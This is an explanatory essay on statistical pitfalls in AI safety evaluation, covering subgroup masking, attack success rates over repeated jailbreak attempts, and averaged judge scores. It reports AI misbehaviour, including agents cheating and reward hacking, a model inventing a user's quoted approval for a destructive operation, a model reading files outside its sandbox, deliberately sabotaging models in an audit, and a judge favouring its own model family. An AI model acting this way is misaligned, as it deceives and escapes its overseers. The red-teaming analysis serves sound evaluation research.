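Suppose also that, within each task, the detector flags lies and honest answers equally often, so it cannot tell them apart. In the pooled data, 68% of flagged responses are lies, compared with 32% of unflagged responses, and the correlation between flags and lies is 0.36, because the detector has learned to recognise role-play.

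The covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, splits in the same way as the variance. With $T$ for the task,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y \mid T)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid T],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T]\big).$$

The first term, the average relationship within tasks, is zero for this detector, so the whole correlation comes from the second term, the relationship between the task averages. Researchers can test for this problem by calculating the correlation within each task.

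*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls this version Yule's association paradox. It typically arises when two things have a common cause. People who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments are a milder case. A student model's improvement correlated with its similarity to its supervisor, but much of that correlation seems to have come from the difference in accuracy between the two models. Similar caution applies to Braun and colleagues' warning signs for steering, because a correlation between datasets may not hold between inputs within one dataset.

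Agents with cheating neighbours cheated more often, but this could be because some parts of the network had easier opportunities to cheat. Vaid also varied what the agents saw, which helps separate a direct effect from this common cause. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record of their teammates' work. This supports the conclusion that seeing a cheat makes agents more likely to cheat.

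### A good total over a bad subgroup

Most safety benchmarks give every model the same items, so a full reversal between models can't occur. The more common problem is masking, where a good overall score hides a bad subgroup. Take a fixed test with 900 English requests and 100 in a rarer language, and compare model A with a third model, C:

| | English | Rarer language | Average over requests | Average over languages |
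|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 16% |
| Model C | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

A is better if every request has equal weight, and C is better if every language does. Neither weighting is wrong, but testers often use whichever one results from the sizes of a benchmark's parts. BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, has 6,880 questions about race and 864 about sexual orientation, so an average over its questions gives race about eight times as much weight as sexual orientation.

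Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found that overall scores on BBQ can hide different results within the benchmark. They trained three open models on its gender questions to reduce gender bias, then measured the effect on other kinds of bias. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must say which one is good at the job. It has no relevant information, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half of the questions give enough information to choose.

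| Model | Accuracy gain, all questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.52% | 2.81% | 26.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.56% | 3.68% | 11.43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.69% | 2.93% | 5.46% |

These averages over several kinds of bias are all positive. But on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. Overall accuracy for physical appearance still rose because gains on the clear questions outweighed this drop.

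Paraschou and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because the models answered the same questions before and after training and the two subgroups moved in opposite directions. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes cases where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others go against it. The distinction matters in practice because reweighting can correct an average distorted by the mix of questions, but no single average can describe a method that helps on one kind of question and does harm on another.

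Some of the gain for Mistral may have little to do with bias. Before training, it often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. After training, the share of valid replies rose by about 4% to 11%, depending on the kind of bias. Paraschou and colleagues calculated accuracy over all questions, including those without a valid reply. If they had dropped the invalid replies, they would have compared different sets of questions before and after training, which could have allowed a true reversal.

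*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when testers compare a model's answers with public opinion, errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose 70% of young people and 30% of old people support a policy, but a model predicts 30% and 70%. If the two groups are the same size, the model's national estimate of 50% is correct, even though its estimate for each group is off by 40 points. The paper recommends reporting the largest subgroup error alongside the national figure.

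A threshold chosen on pooled data can also hide weak subgroups. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate a question and then either act on their answer or defer. With one threshold for all questions, wrong actions used up 8% to 14% of the error budget in most subgroups where the system acted. In law and three types of reasoning question, they used up 24% to 28%, and only 71% to 81% of the answers the system acted on were correct. These subgroups stayed within their error budgets but were clearly less reliable, and the paper suggests giving each subgroup its own threshold.

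### Twenty-five scenarios in one number

Gray Swan's reward hacking test is a recent example of averaging over very different situations. The tracker's front page gives one figure per model, the "mean of 25 scenarios", and doesn't show how much the scores vary between scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan publishes full data for each model and environment. That data would show readers which environments a model cheats in, although one environment can still combine several scenarios.

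The spread matters most for models with low scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs on average. An agent would get roughly that score if it cheated in about one run in 25 in every scenario, or if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24. An agent with the second pattern would be completely unreliable in one kind of situation. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but this interval describes the uncertainty of the mean and doesn't distinguish the two patterns.

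Results also differ between types of harm. Gray Swan gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (ways of manipulating users). The seven models with the lowest reward hacking rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection. Any overall safety ranking would depend on how much weight each test gets.

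One response is to report the worst-group score, which is the failure rate in the subgroup where the model does worst. It is 30% for model A and 10% for model C, which makes the weakness in the rarer language obvious. The score doesn't reflect improvements in other subgroups, so it works better alongside an average than as a replacement.

Another option is to require a pass on every important check. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI advice for operating industrial plants. A recommendation must pass checks on its evidence, its understanding of the hazard, the system's authority to act and the physical consequences, among others. If it fails any of them, it gets no overall score and can't enter the ranking, so a correct diagnosis can't make up for a dangerous instruction. Testers could set a similar pass mark for each language or type of harm, but with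 many subgroups and few requests in each, a safe model would often fail one by chance.

### How many bad subgroups are chance findings?

A tester who looks at enough subgroups will probably find a bad one even if the model is equally safe in all of them. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

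The worst-group score can also mislead, because chance variation in small samples can make a subgroup look less safe than it is. If a model fails on 5% of requests in each of 20 subgroups, and testers use 50 requests per subgroup, the worst observed failure rate will average about 11%, more than twice the true rate.

Combining categories makes the subgroups even smaller. Five languages, six types of harm and four user groups give 120 combinations, so a test with 1,200 requests would have only ten for each. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that good results for age and gender separately don't guarantee good results for young women, so testers can't safely ignore the combinations.

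Researchers who choose the subgroups before seeing the results are much less tempted to search for a striking one. Vaid registered all 17 experiments in advance. Paraschou and colleagues used categories that BBQ's creators had already defined, though they still ran many tests.

Researchers can also correct for the number of tests, most simply with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by that number. Paraschou and colleagues' results for ambiguous questions involve about 30 tests, from three models and ten subgroups, so the corrected threshold is 0.05/30, or roughly 0.0017. The decline on physical appearance meets this threshold in all three models (p < 0.001). Llama's decline on disability (p < 0.05) doesn't, and its decline on sexual orientation (p < 0.01) may not. Even the strongest results are probably a little less certain than they look, because BBQ contains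 several versions of the same scenario and the significance test treats them as independent.

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but requires more test requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 15%, testers need about 140 requests in each of the two subgroups without a correction, and about 260 if they correct for 20 comparisons. If the number of requests is fixed, the correction makes real problems easier to miss, and in safety work missing a real problem may be worse than raising a false alarm.

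Partial pooling avoids a strict choice between believing a subgroup's result and ignoring it. It moves each subgroup's estimate towards the overall mean, and moves it further when there is less data:

$$\hat\theta_g = B_g\, y_g + (1 - B_g)\,\bar y, \qquad B_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}.$$

Here $y_g$ is the observed rate in the subgroup, $\bar y$ is the overall rate, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates between subgroups, and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the observed rate. Suppose the overall failure rate is 5%, the true rates vary by about 3 points, and one subgroup has an observed rate of 16%. The estimate of that subgroup's true rate is about 10% if it has 50 requests and about 15% if it has 500. Mixed models can estimate the necessary quantities from the data.

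Partial pooling can make a small but dangerous subgroup look safer than it is. Testers can check suspicious subgroups directly by testing them again with new requests. If 20 subgroups are equally safe, a first round at the 5% level will flag one of them on average, and a second round will flag that one again only about 5% of the time. Until they have retested, testers can follow *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, which lists its weak subgroups as "failure candidates" and doesn't claim that the system is equally safe everywhere.

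## What does an attack success rate over many attempts say about each prompt?

An attack success rate over many attempts counts a prompt as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. The rate is roughly the share of prompts on which a single attempt has a better than one in N chance of success, where N is the number of attempts. It doesn't show how far above or below one in N the chance is for any particular prompt. Two sets of prompts with the same success rate for one attempt can therefore have very different rates for a hundred, and an attack that does worse than another over a few attempts can do better over many.

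### From one attempt to many

Here, the per-example rate $p_i$ is the chance that one attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds. ASR@1, the attack success rate for one attempt, is the average of $p_i$ over the $K$ prompts in a test.

One attempt fails with probability $1-p_i$. If attempts are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^N$. ASR@N is the average of this probability over the prompts:

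$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big].$$

The formula doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts then have a better chance than earlier ones.

Here are three made-up sets of 100 prompts, all with an ASR@1 of 1%:

| Rates in the set | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
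| 0.1 on ten prompts, 0 on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. If ASR@1 is $m$, then ASR@N can't be lower than $m$ or higher than $1-(1-m)^N$. It is highest when every prompt has the same success rate, because extra attempts make no difference for prompts that always or never work.

Even a second attempt gives some information about the spread. Expanding the formula for $N=2$ gives

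$$\operatorname{Var}(p) = 2m - m^2 - \text{ASR@}2,$$

which is the between-example part of the variance. It is zero for the first set and 0.0099 for the last.

As $N$ grows, ASR@N depends mostly on how many prompts have very low per-attempt success rates. A prompt with a rate of $1/N$ has a 63% chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts. The chance is 95% if the rate is three times as high and about 10% if it is a tenth as high.

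*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a prompt only if all $k$ attempts succeed. The expected score is then the average of $p^k$, which for large $k$ depends on the prompts with rates close to 1. For 100 attempts, the score is almost zero for the first set in the table and 1% for the last. It measures how dependable an attack is, while ASR@N matters to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer.

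### Comparing rates with different numbers of attempts

Papers often call both ASR@1 and ASR@N the "attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two attacks on Llama 2 13B with published rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate came from generating 392 responses to each prompt and judging the most promising one, while the second came from judging a single response to each prompt. An attack that succeeds on a prompt only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates don't show which attack is better.

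Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled two Llama 2 models 49 times on each of 100 prompts, under 49 settings for how the model picks its words. ASR@1 stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered the success rate of many prompts and raised that of others from almost zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the small increases near zero made at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely for those prompts.

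They also repeated 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% over about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable, but the result shows that researchers should compare new attacks with plain repetition.

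### Exponential on each prompt, a power law on average

If each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. This probability decays exponentially as $N$ grows, halving about every 69 attempts when $p = 0.01$.

Averages over many prompts seemed to follow a different rule. Earlier studies of repeated attacks, and of repeated attempts at maths problems, had found that

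$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) \approx a N^{-b}$$

for constants $a$ and $b$. When ASR@N is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of prompts that are still unbroken. Under this power law, multiplying the number of attempts by ten always cuts that quantity by the same factor, which is much slower than exponential decay.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both patterns can hold at once. The easy prompts break first and leave the harder ones, so the share of unbroken prompts falls more and more slowly, even though each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. Suppose the prompts' per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The unbroken share after $N$ attempts is then exactly $1/(N+1)$, or 10% after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every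 prompt had a rate of 0.5 instead, ASR@1 would be the same, but only 0.2% would be unbroken after 9 attempts and practically none after 99.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove which distributions of rates produce a power law. Suppose that the density of prompts with rate $p$ behaves like $C p^{b-1}$ as $p$ approaches zero. For large $N$, only prompts with very low rates are still unbroken, so

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx \int_0^\infty e^{-pN}\, C p^{b-1}\, dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\, N^{-b},$$

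where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a power law with exponent $b$ requires this density near zero. If $b$ is 1, the density is level there. If $b$ is below 1, prompts pile up near zero and the unbroken share falls slowly.

They tested this explanation on existing data for 159 harmful prompts, with up to 10,000 attempts on each. The decay was exponential on individual prompts, while the averages for most models followed a power law. The fitted curves for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both start at an ASR@1 of about 2.6%, so a test with one attempt per prompt would have shown no difference between them. But their exponents are 0.395 and 0.492, so the curves predict that after 10,000 attempts about 9% of prompts remain unbroken for GPT-4o and 4% for GPT-4o mini.

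Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its share of unbroken prompts fell faster than any power law. Every prompt broke within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no group of prompts with extremely low attack success rates to slow the decline.

The attack data are limited because the original researchers stopped attacking each prompt after the first success and ran attempts in batches of 60, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. The number of attempts before a first success has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so it gives only a rough estimate of one prompt's success rate. The maths data are cleaner because they include 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems.

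It isn't obvious why rates should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose items with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern than a messy one. If so, the exponent depends partly on who wrote the prompts, and the same model could have a different exponent on a different list of prompts.

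### Estimating the distribution

With $n$ attempts on a prompt and $c$ successes, there is an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts,

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N},$$

but only if $n$ is at least $N$. A tempting shortcut for larger $N$ is to put the observed rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^N$. This usually gives too low an answer. A prompt with a true rate of 0.005 has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The shortcut then predicts that it will never break, although it has a 99.3% chance of breaking within 1,000 attempts.

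Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a single distribution to the success rates of all the prompts. Prompts with no successes still contribute, because the fitted distribution must put the right share of prompts in the range too low to measure. They then use this distribution to calculate the success rate for any number of attempts.

On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the averages. It needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The tests on real data showed only that the two methods gave similar exponents, which agreed more closely on the maths problems than on the attacks.

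Forecasting the worst query at deployment is a related problem, but there $N$ counts different queries instead of repeated attempts at the same one.

### The Beta distribution and reversed rankings

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is ASR@1. Near zero it has the shape required by Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem, with $\alpha$ as the exponent, so for large $N$

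$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks, labelled A, B and C here, on 159 prompts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the target and one of their two judges, the results were:

| Attack | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | ASR@1 implied by the fit | Measured ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| B | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
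| C | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | Almost 100% |

Attack A is the best of the three attacks with one attempt and the worst with 1,000. Attack B overtakes it by 15 attempts. Attack A's fitted distribution of success rates per prompt is heaviest at the two ends, so the attack works almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others. Under that distribution, about 26% of prompts have a success rate below 1 in 1,000, which is close to the 25% on which the attack never succeeded in 1,000 attempts.

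Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly with the number of attempts when $\alpha$ is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly. Once $N$ is large, ten times as many attempts leave 69% of the unbroken prompts still unbroken if $\alpha$ is 0.16, but only 10% if it is 0.99.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To predict ASR@N from a smaller test with $n$ attempts per prompt, Feng and colleagues use the number of successes on each prompt to estimate $\alpha$. They then start from the measured ASR@n and extrapolate:

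$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

If 37% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.16, the formula predicts that about 26% will be unbroken after 1,000.

They checked the predictions on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. The mean absolute error for ASR@1000 was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut that uses each prompt's observed rate. The introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the errors listed for the 12 combinations average 1.66, which matches the abstract.

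The errors behind that average range from 0 to 6 points. The largest was for attack B on GPT-4.1-mini with the second judge, where the method predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%, so it overestimated the number of unbroken prompts by about half. In several other settings, nearly every prompt broke within 1,000 attempts, which made a large error unlikely.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 settings. It was borderline in one and failed in two, apparently because too many prompts had rates close to 0 or 1. The average prediction error was about 1.2 points in the nine settings where the distribution passed and 2.9 in the other three. Passing is only moderate evidence that the rates follow a Beta distribution, since a test on 159 prompts can't rule out other distributions with similar shapes.

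If some prompts never work, the share of unbroken prompts eventually stops falling. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a group of prompts with a success rate of zero, but small tests can't identify that group. A prompt with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of remaining unbroken after 1,000 attempts, so it usually looks the same as a prompt that can't be broken.

When the total number of attempts is limited, testing more prompts can be better than making more attempts on each one. For one typical distribution and a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ most precisely with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 prompts. When they used only 40 of their 159 prompts, with 100 attempts on each, the average prediction error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

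### The case for a log-normal distribution

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the power law is only an approximation. It models the success rate on each prompt as $p = e^{-E}$, where $E$ measures how hard the prompt is to break and follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The rates then have a log-normal distribution.

A log-normal distribution has fewer prompts with extremely low rates than any power law does. After $N$ attempts, the unbroken prompts are mostly those with $E$ above $\log N$, which lie further and further out on the bell curve as $N$ grows. The unbroken share still looks like a power law over a short range, but its exponent keeps rising. For very large $N$, it is roughly

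$$b(N) \approx \frac{\log N - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

Biroli tested this on 400 prompts with two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. He fitted the distribution to tests with up to 100 attempts and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 attempts per prompt. This table gives the local exponent, meaning the value of $b$ that best describes the curve around each number of attempts, for the 7-billion-parameter model:

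| Attempts | Measured, lenient judge | Measured, strict judge | Log-normal prediction, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

A true power law would have the same exponent in every row. With the strict judge, if the exponent had stayed at 0.24 after the first 100 attempts, 44% of the prompts still unbroken at that point would have remained unbroken after 3,000 attempts. The measured exponents imply that only about 22% did.

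Biroli also compared the predictions of three fits between 100 and 10,000 attempts. For the same model, these are the typical factors by which each fit missed the unbroken share, where 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Strict | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Both must agree | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The log-normal fit was also the most accurate for the smaller model. The fit's advantage doesn't seem to come from having more parameters. The full theory has five parameters because it also covers repeated responses to the same version of a prompt, but ASR@N depends almost entirely on $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The log-normal fit also did better than the Beta distribution on prompts that Biroli had left out of the fitting.

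Feng and colleagues' results may show the same pattern. Their method underestimated ASR@1000 in nine of the 12 settings and overestimated it in two. They leave explaining this bias to future work. A rising exponent would cause it, because their formula keeps the exponent fixed after the small test, but other departures from the Beta distribution could also cause it.

### What happens at large N

The unbroken share depends on the distribution of rates as follows:

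| Distribution of rates | Unbroken share as $N$ grows |
|---|---|
| The same rate on every prompt | Falls exponentially |
| Beta | Falls as a power law with a fixed exponent |
| Log-normal | Falls faster than any power law, but slower than exponentially |
| Some prompts with a rate of zero | Levels off at the share of those prompts |

These predictions assume an unlimited supply of prompts. In a finite list with no unbreakable prompts, one prompt has the lowest rate, and once $N$ is well above one divided by that rate, this prompt accounts for almost all of the remaining average. The curve then becomes exponential whatever the original distribution. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential decay as a property of the attacks. Biroli attributes it to the limited number of prompts. When he took random subsets of his 400 prompts, the switch came later in larger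 subsets. Schaeffer and colleagues explain the Llama 3 8B result similarly, saying there were too few difficult prompts for that model.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Errors by the judge also accumulate over many attempts. If the judge catches a share $t$ of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for a single attempt gives an observed rate of

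$$q = t\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers from a model that never gives a harmful response. The model's ASR@1 is only 1%, but its ASR@100 is 63%.

False alarms also hide the prompts with very low rates, because no observed rate can fall below $f$. In Biroli's tests on the smaller Qwen model, the lenient judge flagged 4.4% of responses and the strict one 0.3%. Human checks of 500 responses suggested that 14% of the lenient judge's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the strict judge's. On the 20 hardest prompts, 2 of the 97 responses that only the lenient judge flagged were harmful, so the measured rates on those prompts were mostly that judge's error rate. This helps explain why its curve became exponential after only about 100 attempts.

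The judges also missed harmful responses. Humans checked 96 responses that both judges had passed and found that 3 were harmful. The two judges passed about 3.8 million responses in total, so they probably missed more harmful responses than they caught.

### What data would decide between the distributions?

The most direct way to tell a Beta distribution from a log-normal one is to plot the local exponent over a wide range of $N$. It should level off for the Beta and keep rising for the log-normal. This would take thousands of prompts, because the unbroken share soon depends on very few of them. With 159 prompts, for example, an unbroken share of 1% is only one or two prompts. Researchers would also need to make the same number of attempts on every prompt, without stopping at the first success, and use a judge whose false-alarm rate is well below $1/N$.

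Even a large number of attempts can't distinguish the fits if most prompts never break. Biroli repeated the experiment with 200 prompts from the benchmark that Feng and colleagues used. With the strict judge, 86 of them never broke in 1,950 attempts, and all three fits predicted the unbroken share almost equally well. The fits differ most when an attack has broken most of the prompts but enough remain unbroken to measure the decline.

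The exponents measured so far favour the log-normal distribution, but the evidence comes mainly from two small models in the same family. Feng and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1-mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither study included the most capable models, and the hardest prompts for those models may not follow the same distribution. If the exponent rises for them too, a developer who extrapolates a power law from 100 attempts will overestimate how many prompts remain safe after 10,000.

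## How can a low average judge score hide severe misbehaviour?

In a large audit, a few transcripts with terrible behaviour barely change the average score, and many transcripts with trivial faults can raise it just as much. Averaging over several qualities or several judges can also make a dangerous response look acceptable. The individual scores may still reveal the problem. In a 2026 test at Anthropic, average scores exposed only one of three deliberately sabotaging models, and a researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

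### How an automated audit produces a score

Chen and colleagues checked their winning methods with Petri, an automated audit. In such audits, an investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a judge model grades each transcript, often from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst). The auditors then average the grades for each kind of behaviour over all transcripts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a typical audit. The two are versions of one model with different safeguards. The investigator held about 4,100 sessions with each model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. It could write the model's instructions, play the user, invent the results of the model's actions and rewind a conversation to try something else. A separate judge scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions.

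The judge generally scored every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also got a score for sexual content. If only 5% of scenarios give a model an opportunity for a certain kind of misbehaviour, a model that scores 10 in all of those and 1 everywhere else averages 1.45. Anthropic warns that this often makes absolute scores hard to interpret, and uses them mainly to compare models.

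### What the card reports besides scores

According to the card's summary of the audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

Anthropic also describes individual incidents and gives rough rates for them. When it monitored internal use, it found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation and made up a quotation from the user granting it. In one of thousands of trials at an outside partner, the model read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity, partly because the model altered nothing and didn't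 try to hide what it had done.

An average judge score would not reveal misbehaviour that occurs in only one completion in 10,000. If that completion scored 10 and the rest scored 1, the mean would be 1.0009. Anthropic opened the alignment chapter of an earlier system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, with a highlight on "rare, highly-capable reckless actions". Anthropic also accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of audit sessions.

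### Two audits with the same average

Here are two made-up audits of 1,000 transcripts each:

| | Transcripts scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 10 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.015 |
| Model B | 956 | 0 | 44 | 1.40 | 0.058 |

Model A often has a trivial fault but never does anything serious. Model B behaves perfectly in most sessions but as badly as the scale allows in 44. B's standard error is almost four times as large as A's, but both error bars would look tiny on a chart that runs from 1 to 10.

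A low mean does limit how many bad transcripts there can be. If the lowest possible score is 1 and the mean is $m$, then

$$\text{share of transcripts scoring at least } t \;\le\; \frac{m-1}{t-1}.$$

A mean score of 1.4 is a weak guarantee against severe misbehaviour, because up to 4.4% of transcripts could still score 10, or up to 8% could score 6 or more. In an audit of 4,100 transcripts with that mean, as many as 182 could have the worst possible score.

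### The steps between grades

A scale from 1 to 10 is ordinal: it ranks transcripts but doesn't define how much worse each grade is than the one below. Taking a mean treats all the steps as equal, so one transcript that goes from 1 to 10 counts the same as nine transcripts that go from 1 to 2. If a 2 stands for a slightly evasive answer and a 10 for an attempt to destroy someone's data, few people would consider those changes equally bad.

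Some scales clearly have unequal steps. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale Anthropic used for the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence for a state is weak or the state isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the state is connected to a concrete choice. The step from 5 to 6 therefore matters more than the step from 3 to 4. Anthropic reported the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more, which was 43% for evaluation awareness (treating the situation as a test and acting on that).

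Unequal steps between grades can change which model looks safer. Suppose model C has 970 transcripts scored 1 and 30 scored 10. Its mean is 1.27, so it looks safer than model A, whose mean is 1.40. If we count the worst grade as 100 instead of 10, the order of the grades stays the same, but C's mean rises to 3.97 while A's stays at 1.40.

The ranking avoids this problem only if one model has, for every grade, no more transcripts at or above that grade than the other model. That isn't true of A and C, because A has more transcripts scoring at least 2 (40% against 3%) and C has more scoring at least 3 (3% against none). Which of them is safer therefore depends on how much worse we consider a 10 than a 2.

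### Good qualities that offset a dangerous one

Combining several qualities into one score creates a similar problem within a single response. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) studied how well language models grade chatbot replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Their scale rates each reply from 0 (worst) to 5 (best) on six qualities and combines the ratings in a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on crisis handling and 20% on empathy.

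Crisis handling has 30% of the weight in the combined score, so even a complete failure at it can lower the total by at most 1.5 points. A reply to someone in crisis that scores 0 for crisis handling and 5 for everything else would still get 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. The strictest of the three judges in the study gave an average combined score of 3.67 across all replies, so this reply would look only slightly worse than average.

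Raising the weight of the failed quality helps, but the other qualities can still make up for part of the failure. Nothing can make up for a score of 0 under the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used, or for a failed check under ADMITBench's pass-or-fail rule.

### Averaging the judges

Testers often average several judges so that their individual errors cancel out. If judge $j$ has a consistent bias $b_j$ and a random error $e_j$, the error of the average of $J$ judges is

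$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e_j.$$

Adding judges shrinks the second term if their random errors are independent, but it doesn't remove the first term. A single lenient judge can have a large effect on a panel of three.

Keeman and Keeman had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 3,000 replies written by models from the same companies. On crisis handling, the Google judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) marked 9.7% of the relevant replies as failures, while the OpenAI judge marked 26.7% and the Anthropic judge 30.8%. The Google judge also scored replies from its own model family about one point higher than the other two judges did.

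In the most dangerous example, a user had the means of self-harm at hand. The chatbot replied warmly but didn't offer crisis resources or involve a parent who was present. The Google judge gave the reply 5 out of 5 for both crisis handling and empathy. The average across the three judges was above 3 for crisis handling, where only a score below 2.5 counts as a failure. Their average for empathy was above 4, while a psychologist gave the reply 0.

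A weighted average can reduce the influence of a lenient judge. If the Google judge gives a reply 5 for crisis handling and the other two judges give it 2, equal weights produce a 3, which passes. Keeman and Keeman propose weights of 10% for the Google judge and 45% for each of the others, which would produce a 2.3 and a failure. Testers could also act on the lowest score, but they would then have to deal with the strictest judge's false alarms. When the judges only had to classify whether a crisis was present, the Anthropic judge missed 2 of the 12 or so cases that the psychologist identified and flagged 15 where he saw no crisis.

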